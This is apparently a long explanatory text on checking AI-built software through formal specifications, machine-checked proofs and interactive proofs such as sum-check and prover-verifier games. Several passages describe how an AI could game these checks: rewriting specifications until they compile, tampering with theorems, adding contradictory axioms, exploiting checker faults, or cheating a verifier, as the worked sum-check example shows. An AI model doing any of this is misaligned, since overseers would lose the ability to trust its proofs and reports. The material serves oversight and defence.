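Specifications that copy the program are also easier to verify. One problem in the study is to count the cells in a diamond that gains a ring of cells at each step. When GPT-5.5 was given only a correct program, it used the program's formula, 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, as the specification, and verification succeeded at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the diamond ring by ring, and the tool could not prove that the formula matched this definition. The ring-by-ring version is still more useful to an overseer because it would expose a wrong formula that a copied specification would repeat.

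### Checking the specification itself

Specifications are often shorter and simpler than the systems they govern, which makes them easier to inspect. But a short specification can rest on definitions with surprising consequences. One statement that Zhang and colleagues tested was that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses always contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but lacks the identity matrix, so the Lean translation of the statement is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it 10 may not have known about the convention.

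Another way to check a specification is to have two teams each write one from the same wish and then try to prove the two equivalent. If they fail, they may have understood the wish differently, or the proof may just be too hard. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations. Automatic tools proved 113 pairs equivalent and could not settle the other 70. Equivalent versions can still share a mistake, and different AI models tend to make similar ones, so drafts from two companies' models may be less independent than they look.

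Testing a specification takes less work. The simplest test is to check whether it allows a particular output. For example, a sorting specification that says only "the output is in order" allows an empty list for the input 3, 1, 2, and anyone who tried that example would notice the problem.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose, and they wrote a tool that disables parts of it at random and reruns verification. If the damaged program still passes, the specification does not require what the disabled parts did. The tool rediscovered IronFleet's missing requirement after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function it altered.

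A third approach is to test a specification by what it implies. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. No one would want this behavior, so the specification had to be incomplete. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics, judging a formal statement by its consequences.

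### When an AI drafts the specification too

An overseer who cannot write formal specifications will be tempted to let the AI write them. That removes much of the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues credit for the lack of protocol bugs, because if the AI misunderstands what the overseer wants, the same mistake can appear in both the program and the specification.

The AI can also change a specification to make it compile. When Zhang and colleagues let their agent read Lean's error messages and try again, the share of translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. The judges accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps as faithful, compared with 12% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably take more steps, which may explain part of the difference. Nothing in the experiment suggests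 that the agent meant to deceive anyone, but an AI trying to get a bad program accepted could use the same method deliberately.

More capable models may also write specifications that are harder to read. In Wang and colleagues' test, 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications could not be classified. The model tended to add its own helper functions and axioms. The researchers say that some of these specifications may well have been correct, but an overseer would still have difficulty deciding whether to sign one.

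The overseer could ask the AI for a plain-language explanation, but the explanation may not match the formal text. OpenAI published a formal proof in Lean and a written paper showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that their arguments differ. For example, one estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

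Another AI could review the draft. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AIs to check that the translations preserved the meaning. One reader looked through a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and found none without a fatal error. Later models seem to be better reviewers. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review rejected translations, and the models agreed with human reviewers at least as often as the humans agreed with each other. They also found two errors that most of the human reviewers had missed. AI review is therefore useful, as long as the reviewer has nothing to gain from approving the draft.

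Whether the overseer can still read the specification depends on the job. The rules for who may log in to a grid computer could fit on a page, but a specification for running the whole grid could easily be too long for anyone to follow. The overseer can skip the intermediate steps, because the checker will reject any that are false. But the checker accepts axioms and assumptions without proof, so somebody has to read those, along with the requirements and every definition they use. If nobody can, the safest policy is to refuse the specification, just as the officer would refuse software without a proof. This will sometimes mean turning down good software, or splitting a job into parts small enough to specify clearly.

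### Reviewing a specification

The officer could review the login specification as follows.

1. Write the wish in ordinary language before seeing a formal draft. Include examples of people who should get in and people who should not, such as a former employee with an old password-reset link.
2. Have someone draft the requirements from the wish without seeing the program. If an AI drafts them, use a different one from the AI that writes the program.
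3. Read every assumption and axiom, and follow each definition back to something familiar. Find out what happens with an empty password, a missing record or a date that does not exist.
4. Check that the specification accepts the good examples and refuses the bad ones. Confirm that at least one realistic case meets all the assumptions.
5. Break the program in several ways, for example by letting an expired password through, and make sure that verification fails each time. Then give the checker a statement that is plainly false and make sure that it objects.
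6. List what the proof leaves out, including the connecting code, the hardware and the behaviour of staff. Give somebody the job of testing each item.
7. Freeze the approved text. If the AI later asks for a change because a proof failed, review the change as a new specification.

Some warning signs should send the officer back to an earlier step:

- The proof is much easier than the task. A one-line proof that a sorting program works probably means that the specification asks for too little.
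- The specification uses the same formula or the same unusual special case as the program, so it may have copied a bug.
- A condition introduces something and then never uses it. One of the agent's translations in *Beyond Compilation* did this with a condition about every loop in a region, which made the condition true in all cases.
- The draft compiled only after a long series of repairs.
- The AI has added axioms, or has written its own version of a definition that already exists in a standard library.
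- Two careful readers disagree about whether the specification allows a particular case. The officer should settle that case in plain language first, because the wish itself may be unclear.

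## Requiring a machine-checked proof of what an AI builds

Once the safety officer has approved a specification for the login software, the AI can start writing. The rest of the procedure is short.

1. The officer stores the approved specification where the AI cannot change it.
2. The AI returns a program and a formal proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checking program goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it.
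4. The company installs the program only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise the AI can try again.

The AI can attempt a proof as often as it needs to. Unlike the graph test, checking a formal proof involves no luck, so a false claim fails no matter how many times the AI tries. If the checker has a bug, though, every attempt is another chance to hit it.

### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described this procedure as a way for the core of an operating system to safely run programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code and tried it on packet filters, small programs that pick out particular network messages. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds,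 and after that the filter could run at full speed with no further safety checks.

Necula's 1997 follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, adds that the receiving computer can check the proof without cryptography or consulting anyone else. A digital signature would identify who wrote the program, but the proof is about what the program does, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a trusted colleague or an AI.

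Suppose the login software keeps a table of ten accounts, numbered 0 to 9. The program receives an account number *i*, tests that 0 ≤ *i* and *i* < 10, and then reads entry *i*. The safety policy lets it read only entries 0 to 9, since "entry 10" would be whatever comes next in the computer's memory, possibly someone's password. The company's own tool works out from the program's text that the proof must show that, for every whole number *i*, if 0 ≤ *i* and *i* < 10, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9. The proof takes one step, because a whole number below 10 is at most 9.

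Suppose the AI makes a common mistake and writes *i* ≤ 10 in the test. The statement to prove becomes "if 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9", which is false when *i* is 10. The AI could still write a proof that contains the line "10 ≤ 9", but no rule of the checker allows that line, so the checker rejects the proof. The AI must not supply the statement itself, or it could prove something true about a different program.

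### Why a small checker is enough

A proof checker's kernel uses only a few kinds of step, and it tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by one of them. Finding the proof may have taken insight, luck or months of failed attempts, but the kernel can check it without any of that history. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that a language model can hallucinate nonsense while writing a proof and do no harm, because the checker will reject it and force the model to try again.

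A good example is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and that about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. On an ordinary engineering project, that would be a reason to inspect everything again, but Lean had checked every line of this proof, so nobody needs to find out which agents were confused.

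A small kernel does not guarantee a small trusted base. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers verified the code of a messaging protocol. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rested on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people have to trust, which would still fill a book of about 500 pages.

The proof also has to be about the program the company will run. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude rewrite some of the company's code in Lean and reason about it there, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call the result good news but point out that such a run does not prove the code correct. Any theorem it produces is about Claude's Lean version, which may differ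 from the original.

One way to avoid this problem is to prove properties of the machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out. The proof then covers the finished program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates the programmer's code into machine code.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The best evidence that AI can do this at scale comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the machine code of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on vast numbers of partly random inputs. In each test, a small program called an entry point passes the input to the library.

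EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that, for each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. On these inputs, it never crashes, never makes a memory error such as reading past the end of a table, and never fails one of the checks its programmers wrote into it. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

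The work described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) took a few weeks. A person reading one line of the proofs every second, without sleeping, would need almost six years to finish. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them instead.

The guarantee has clear limits:

- It holds for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system, running one thread of instructions at a time. Most people run these libraries on other processors, as Anthropic acknowledges.
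- It covers only what the 239 entry points can reach. A library may have other functions that no test calls.
- It rules out crashes and memory errors but not wrong answers. A compression library could meet the requirement and still return a damaged file. To rule that out, someone would have to prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.
- Claude found bugs along the way and fixed some of them before proving the result. In those cases the proof is about the repaired code, and anyone still using the old version has no guarantee.

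Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not prove safe, and invited others to verify the work. An overseer following the procedure would have to refuse those programs, even though some may be safe.

Other researchers are already working on the first limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes proofs about programs for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. These proofs are harder. One standard function, which compares two pieces of text, takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps in a simple RISC-V version, but 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the version Leip's team had to handle. The team started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program, from launch to exit.

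That proof assumes one particular processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash while starting up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. An officer could accept these conditions for a login program, but a crash at launch could be disastrous in software that restarts a power station after a blackout.

### The comparison with seL4

Anthropic contrasts its few weeks of work with the 20 person-years that experts spent verifying seL4, an operating system core. Estimates of that effort depend on what they include. Ammann's letter gives 27 person-years, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives about 25 for design, documentation, programming and proof. The seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand for 7,500 lines of code, about 27 lines of proof per line of code. It left another 1,200 lines of start-up code and 600 lines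 of assembly unverified.

The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the seL4 team proved much more about each line of code. The team proved that the code always does what a detailed specification describes, and never crashing is only a small part of that. A person-year of expert labour is also a different kind of resource from a few weeks of running a large AI model.

A fairer comparison uses the same task for both. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. Theorem says this took about two person-days and estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, or about 350 times as long. The saving would still be large even if that estimate were far off, though textbook material is easier than a working operating system.

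The project also did not need people to write its 1,276 specifications. A tool generated each one from the original Rocq text, since a correct translation has to match the original. Theorem points out that much ordinary programming changes existing code while keeping most of its behaviour, so the same method could work there. It would not help the electricity company with the first version of its login software, which has no original to match.

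### Accepting a result without reading the proof

Four days after the release of the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about how many edges someone has to walk along to get from one corner of a flat-faced shape to another. On a cube, which has six faces, three edges are always enough. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, the longest necessary walk grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, because its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a shape.

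Kalai, who led an open online project in 2010 that tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, reports the result with delight in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). Huiberts had not looked at the proof but writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim".

No one could have confirmed this result by building one of the shapes and measuring it. According to a figure Huiberts got from an AI, the smallest shape in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with 10 billion billion digits. The proof is therefore the only evidence for the result, and Lean's check is the reason to believe the proof before anyone has studied it. Kalai mentions that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study it.

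Mathematicians took decades to get used to relying on computers for proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces this history back to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using computer calculations that people could not check by hand, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof of about 60,000 lines.

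A formal proof also separates such results from others by the same AI. Fortnow repeats OpenAI's warning about its October collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." An overseer who applied the procedure strictly would use only the results with formal proofs. A mistaken belief about shapes in very many dimensions harms nobody, so the overseer would still be taking a bigger risk than Huiberts.

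### What can go wrong

A checker's acceptance can mislead in several ways, and most of them leave a trace.

| What goes wrong | What the overseer sees | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof uses an extra axiom | Acceptance, with an unfamiliar entry in the list of axioms | Have the checker list every axiom that the theorem depends on, and read the new ones |
| The proof has an unfinished step | Acceptance, with a warning | Look for the marker of a missing proof in the same list |
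| Someone misreads the theorem | Acceptance of a different or narrower claim | Compare the theorem with the stored specification |
| The checker has a fault | An ordinary acceptance | Run a second checker that other people wrote |

Lean has three standard axioms, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses no others. If an AI adds an axiom that contradicts the rest, it can prove anything, including that the login software is secure. But extra axioms can also be legitimate. The Ethereum Foundation describes a set of Lean proofs about a processor design that use four extra axioms, two of which state that optional features, such as memory protection, are switched off. Those two are harmless if the features are off, so someone has to check that they are.

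Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on the rest and come back later. The file still compiles, but with a warning that is easy to overlook in a project of millions of lines. The gap also appears in the list of axioms, where it is much easier to spot.

Readers are especially likely to misjudge what has been checked when a paper and a formal proof come out together. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere is also the same for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof is about a single counterexample, while the six accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture,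 but a reader who hears that Lean checked "the result" could easily believe that it checked the larger claim too.

A program called a comparator can do part of the comparison by testing whether the theorem an AI has proved is the same as the one in the overseer's own copy. Anthropic used one to confirm that its version of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the statement in Lean's main library. Axiom, a company that uses AI to verify cryptographic software, uses one to stop its AI from tampering with the theorem to game the task. A comparator will not detect a fault in the specification itself, because both copies contain it.

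A fault in the checker is the hardest problem to see, because a wrongly accepted proof looks like any other accepted proof. Lean has several independently written kernels, and slides from Lean (2026) explain that a disagreement between two of them exposes a fault in at least one. If two kernels check each proof, an AI would need a false proof that gets past both. The kernels could still share a mistake if their developers worked from the same flawed description of the rules. The software around the checker can also fail. IronFleet's build tool, for example, reported success after the program searching for proofs had crashed. The officer should therefore run the check on a computer that the AI cannot alter, and confirm that the kernel finished.

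### The objection from Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This theorem seems to rule out the procedure.

No tester can decide, for every login program, whether it will ever admit an intruder. For any program M, someone could write a login program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, lets everybody in. This login program admits intruders exactly when M finishes. A tester that worked on every login program could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which is the halting problem and is impossible to solve.

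The theorem rules out a perfect tester, but the officer does not need one. The checker only has to decide whether a particular proof is valid, which a simple program can always do, and the officer can refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof. However much AI improves, the officer will have to refuse some safe programs, because not every safe program has a proof. If every one did, a computer could test any program perfectly by searching through all possible proofs while running the program on every possible input, until it found either a proof or an input that lets an intruder in.

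These refusals usually do little harm when the AI writes the program, because it can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. For example, if it cannot prove that a loop will ever meet its stopping condition, it can add a counter that stops the loop after a thousand rounds, which makes it easy to prove that the loop ends. Someone could write a login program that is safe only if an unsolved mathematical conjecture is true, but there is no practical need for such a program.

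The objection is stronger when the overseer has to judge an existing program that nobody wrote with a proof in mind, such as the grid's 30-year-old control software or the AI's own neural network.

### Why neural networks are harder

The officer can rely on verified login software without understanding the network that wrote it. Proving something about the network itself is much harder.

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. In one common kind of network, a unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Ordinary code also has many cases, but programmers divide it into parts with separate jobs, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. Training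 does not produce such divisions, so a proof may have to cover the whole network at once.

In 2017, researchers led by Guy Katz at Stanford University used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of networks of exactly this size, which engineers had designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Reluplex could rule out most combinations without examining them individually, but some proofs still took hours. The researchers also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method fast on every such network would prove that P equals NP.

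Faster methods track only the range of values each unit can produce. Suppose two units both copy an input *x* between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges calculates that it lies between −1 and 1. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to be useful.

Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they have mostly proved only that changing every pixel of a given picture by a tiny amount will not change the label. This can be true even when the label is wrong, such as when a network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post. Requirements were easier to write for the aircraft networks because their inputs were five numbers, such as distance and speed. No one has a formula for whether a picture contains a pedestrian, let alone for whether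 advice is harmful. Language models are also harder to verify because of their scale, since they have billions of weights and run the whole network again for each fragment of text they produce.

An overseer can sometimes avoid the problem by putting ordinary code between the network and the world. *Proofs, Not Prayers* suggests using formal methods to build monitors that enforce detailed rules about which actions an AI may take. At the electricity company, a network could propose commands for the grid, and a monitor could block any that would push a power line above its rated load. AI could prove that the monitor always does this, whatever the network proposes. But the monitor would not stop the network from sending an engineer a misleading report, because nobody has written a formal rule that distinguishes misleading reports from honest ones.

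## Questioning a model through an interactive proof

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions instead of checking every line, as Lean does. One false answer forces the prover to give more false answers, until it makes a claim simple enough for the verifier to check alone.

Suppose the electricity company's grid has 60 switches, each open (0) or closed (1). A formula gives 1 for every combination of switches that overloads a power line and 0 for every other combination. The AI claims that no combination overloads a line. Adding up the formula's values for all combinations gives the number that overload a line, so the AI is claiming that this sum is 0. There are about 1.15 quintillion combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all. The safety officer can instead test the claim with the sum-check protocol,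 which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

### The sum-check protocol

A formula with three variables illustrates the method. Let *g* = 2*x*³ + *xz* + *yz*, where *x*, *y* and *z* can each be 0 or 1. The prover claims that the values of *g* for all eight combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* add up to 12.

1. The prover adds up *g* over *y* and *z* but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 and 11, which add up to 12 as claimed.
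2. The verifier picks a random number, 2. At 2 the polynomial equals 69, so the prover now has to show that *g* with *x* = 2, added up over *y* and *z*, is 69.
3. The prover sends 34 + *Y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The verifier picks 3, which gives 37.
4. The prover sends 16 + 5*Z*. Its values are 16 and 21, which add up to 37. The verifier picks 6, which gives 46.
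5. No open variables remain. The verifier computes *g*(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts.

Each round removes one variable, and the verifier evaluates *g* only once. With three variables this saves nothing, but the 60 switches would take 60 rounds instead of a quintillion evaluations.

The polynomial has a value at 6 even though a switch cannot be in position 6. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three numbers, so a prover that sends the wrong polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, and checking it at a random number will probably reveal the error.

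Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 15. The true polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover sends 8*X*³ + *X* + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 12. This time the verifier happens to pick 3, 5 and 6.

| Round | Prover sends | True polynomial | Random number | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8*X*³ + *X* + 3 | 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1 | 3 | 222 | 223 |
| 2 | 111 | 111 + *Y* | 5 | 111 | 116 |
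| 3 | 54 + 3*Z* | 54 + 8*Z* | 6 | 72 | 102 |

Every message passes its own check. In round 2, for example, 111 + 111 = 222. But the prover ends up claiming that *g*(3, 5, 6) is 72, and the verifier computes 102 and rejects.

The cheat would have worked if the first random number had been 2, because both polynomials equal 69 at 2 and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. The prover could have improved its odds by choosing a first polynomial that matches the true one at three numbers, the most that degree 3 allows. The two later polynomials have degree 1, so each adds at most one number that would let the cheat succeed, for a total of at most five.

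The verifier does its arithmetic in a finite field, for example by keeping only the remainders after division by a prime *p*. It then has *p* numbers to choose from, and a false claim passes with probability at most 5/*p*. This limit is about 5% if *p* is 101, and about one in 460 quadrillion if *p* is 2⁶¹ − 1.

The prover has to send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. Unlike the graph test, sum-check does not need secret coin tosses, so the verifier can announce each number as soon as it receives the polynomial. But a prover that could predict the numbers could cheat successfully every time. The verifier also has to reject any polynomial of higher degree than the formula allows, since such a polynomial could match the true one at many more numbers.

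*iSMC* (2026), about a tool that checks system designs and certifies the results interactively, defines protocols with and without randomness. If a protocol uses no randomness, the prover can work out every question in advance and write down the answers, so a written proof could replace the exchange.

To use sum-check on the grid, the officer turns the formula into a polynomial. "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. If no switch appears more than ten times in the formula, each message contains at most 11 numbers and the whole exchange fits on a few pages. With the prime *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, a false claim passes about once in four quadrillion attempts. Because *p* is larger than the number of combinations, a positive number of overloads cannot leave a remainder of 0 when divided by *p*.

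### What IP = PSPACE promises

In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir built on sum-check to prove IP = PSPACE, the theorem that two sets of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check through an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A computer with 100 bits of memory can go through 2¹⁰⁰ states before repeating one, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion states per second. A verifier could check the result of such a computation in a manageable number of rounds. It could also check whether the first player can force a win in a board game limited to 200 moves, even though a written strategy might have to cover every possible reply. The soundness is statistical, as in the graph test.

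The flaw is that the theorem also gives the honest prover unlimited computing power. To write the first polynomial in sum-check, the prover generally has to add up the formula over every combination of the other variables. With 60 variables, a million computers could do this in about ten minutes. With 200 variables, the number of combinations has 61 digits, which is too many for anyone to add up.

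An AI might correctly conclude that the grid is safe, perhaps through some insight into the grid's design, and still be unable to answer the verifier's first question. The officer would then have to reject a true claim. In general, proving that a computation was correct can take far more work than the computation itself. Shamir's theorem also does not extend to computations that consult people or the web, as Chen and colleagues point out.

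### Proofs that the prover can afford

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced a protocol that avoids this flaw for many computations. Such proofs are called doubly efficient because the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. The prover typically claims that a given program produces a given output on a given input.

The protocol treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, each taking two numbers from the layer before it. The verifier starts with a claim about the output and uses sum-check to reduce it to claims about the previous layer. The verifier repeats this until it reaches the input, which it can look up itself.

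Since every operation has two inputs, each reduction leaves two claims about the previous layer. If the verifier followed up both every time, it would have more than a billion claims after 30 layers. The prover therefore describes that layer's polynomial along a line through the two points the claims are about, and the verifier tests this description at one random point on the line. This replaces the two claims with one, which keeps the verifier's work manageable.

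*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises how long the prover and verifier take. For a regularly structured computation with *S* operations in *L* layers and *n* inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in *S*. The verifier's time is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *L* and log *S*. If *S* is a trillion, log *S* is only about 40, so the verifier can save a great deal of work when the computation has few layers. It saves little or nothing if a trillion operations have to happen one after another. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum extended doubly efficient proofs to long computations that use little memory.

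The electricity company could use such a proof if an AI ran an approved simulation of a blackout. The officer would know, without rerunning the simulation, that it produces the reported result, but not that it resembles a real blackout. Many SNARKs build on the same protocol.

Scientific simulations and neural networks raise another difficulty, because computers round the numbers in them. Existing systems usually prove that someone carried out the rounded computation correctly, which doesn't show how close the result is to the exact answer. Das and colleagues design a protocol that always accepts an honest prover whose result is within a small distance of the exact answer and, with high probability, rejects any prover whose result is outside a larger distance.

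Rounding makes cheating easier. A wrong polynomial rarely equals the true one at a random point, but it may be close. A prover could use this to shrink its error a little in each round until it could pass for rounding error. Das and colleagues prevent this by restricting all the points to a circle, where they can bound how often the difference between two polynomials is small. They also work backwards from the input to set how much error each round may allow. However, the number of digits of precision required in their analysis grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They prove their result as a theorem but do not test it on a real network.

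### Models trained to prove their answers

The protocols so far assume that somebody has programmed the honest prover. A language model learns its behaviour from training, so it may give a correct answer without being able to prove it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give correct answers and prove them. A self-proving model first gives its answer and then responds to questions from a verifier, which people write by hand and prove to be sound.

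They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 21 is 3, and the whole numbers −2 and 3 prove it, because −2 × 30 + 3 × 21 = 3. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 3 divides both 30 and 21. Any number that divides both also divides −2 × 30 + 3 × 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 3. A false answer has no proof. For example, if the model answered 1, it would need whole numbers *u* and *v* with 30*u* + 21*v* = 1, but none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 3.

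The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues compared four ways of training it.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

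After training on plain examples, the model answered correctly but failed to prove its answer for nearly four in ten inputs. An overseer who insisted on proofs would have to discard those answers. Showing the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor, let it prove almost all of its correct answers. It also proved answers that take more steps than its training examples showed, so it was not just copying the method. Rewards helped too, but training with them took four million rounds and works only if the model can already produce some acceptable proofs.

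The paper appeared at a 2025 conference under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, which describes its main distinction. Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that covers every input and every prover. The 96.0% is an average over inputs like those in the test, and the model might prove far fewer of its answers on harder inputs. An overseer can tolerate this combination because a lower average means the verifier rejects more answers, without accepting more wrong ones.

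A sound verifier is also a safe source of rewards, because a model can earn more only by proving more correct answers, apart from the small chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. Amit and colleagues say that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, puts their method into practice. But many of those rewards come from simpler checks, such as comparing an answer with a known one, which do not have the same guarantee.

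The prover in the experiment sent a single message and answered no questions, so the experiment tested whether a model can learn to write proofs more than whether it can learn to respond to questioning. The approach also needs a separately trained model and a sound verifier for each kind of task, and no one knows how to write such a verifier for most of what people ask language models to do.

### Verifiers that learn

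One response is to train the verifier as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets two neural networks against each other. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to say yes, whether or not yes is right.

In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The networks learn a sensible protocol without being given one. The prover sends the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier checks that location. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

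The order in which the players choose their strategies matters. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because any useful information would help the verifier to say no. If the verifier sees the question before choosing, it can pick a strategy that always gives the right answer to that question, without learning how to check anything. The game works best when the verifier chooses its strategy first, expecting the prover to exploit any weakness, and sees the question afterwards. Anil and colleagues prove that every stable outcome of this version is complete and sound, provided that the available strategies include such a protocol. They also found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

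Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that this theorem depends on restrictive assumptions, such as a prover that never acts randomly. They also noted that a prover limited to one message can only supply a written proof. Their own version lets the prover and verifier exchange several messages. In theory, its stable outcomes correspond to valid interactive proofs, and it can handle every problem in PSPACE.

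In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same. It learned to do this almost perfectly when it could ask the prover questions, such as which point in one graph matched a given point in the other. It did not improve when it received only a single message from the prover.

The second experiment was closer to real oversight. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language, with the larger GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Training with questions improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with training it alone. But the verifier trained alone rejected too many programs, and it did much better after the researchers adjusted its training. Some of the 11% may therefore come from comparing against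 a poorly trained verifier.

Hammond and Adam-Day also measured how often the verifier got the same program wrong in all ten attempts, and most versions of the game made this less frequent. This is a useful test for consistent blind spots, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers they trained. They warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and warn that it involves training powerful models to mislead weaker ones.

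### Making answers easier for people to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* whether such games could also help people. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

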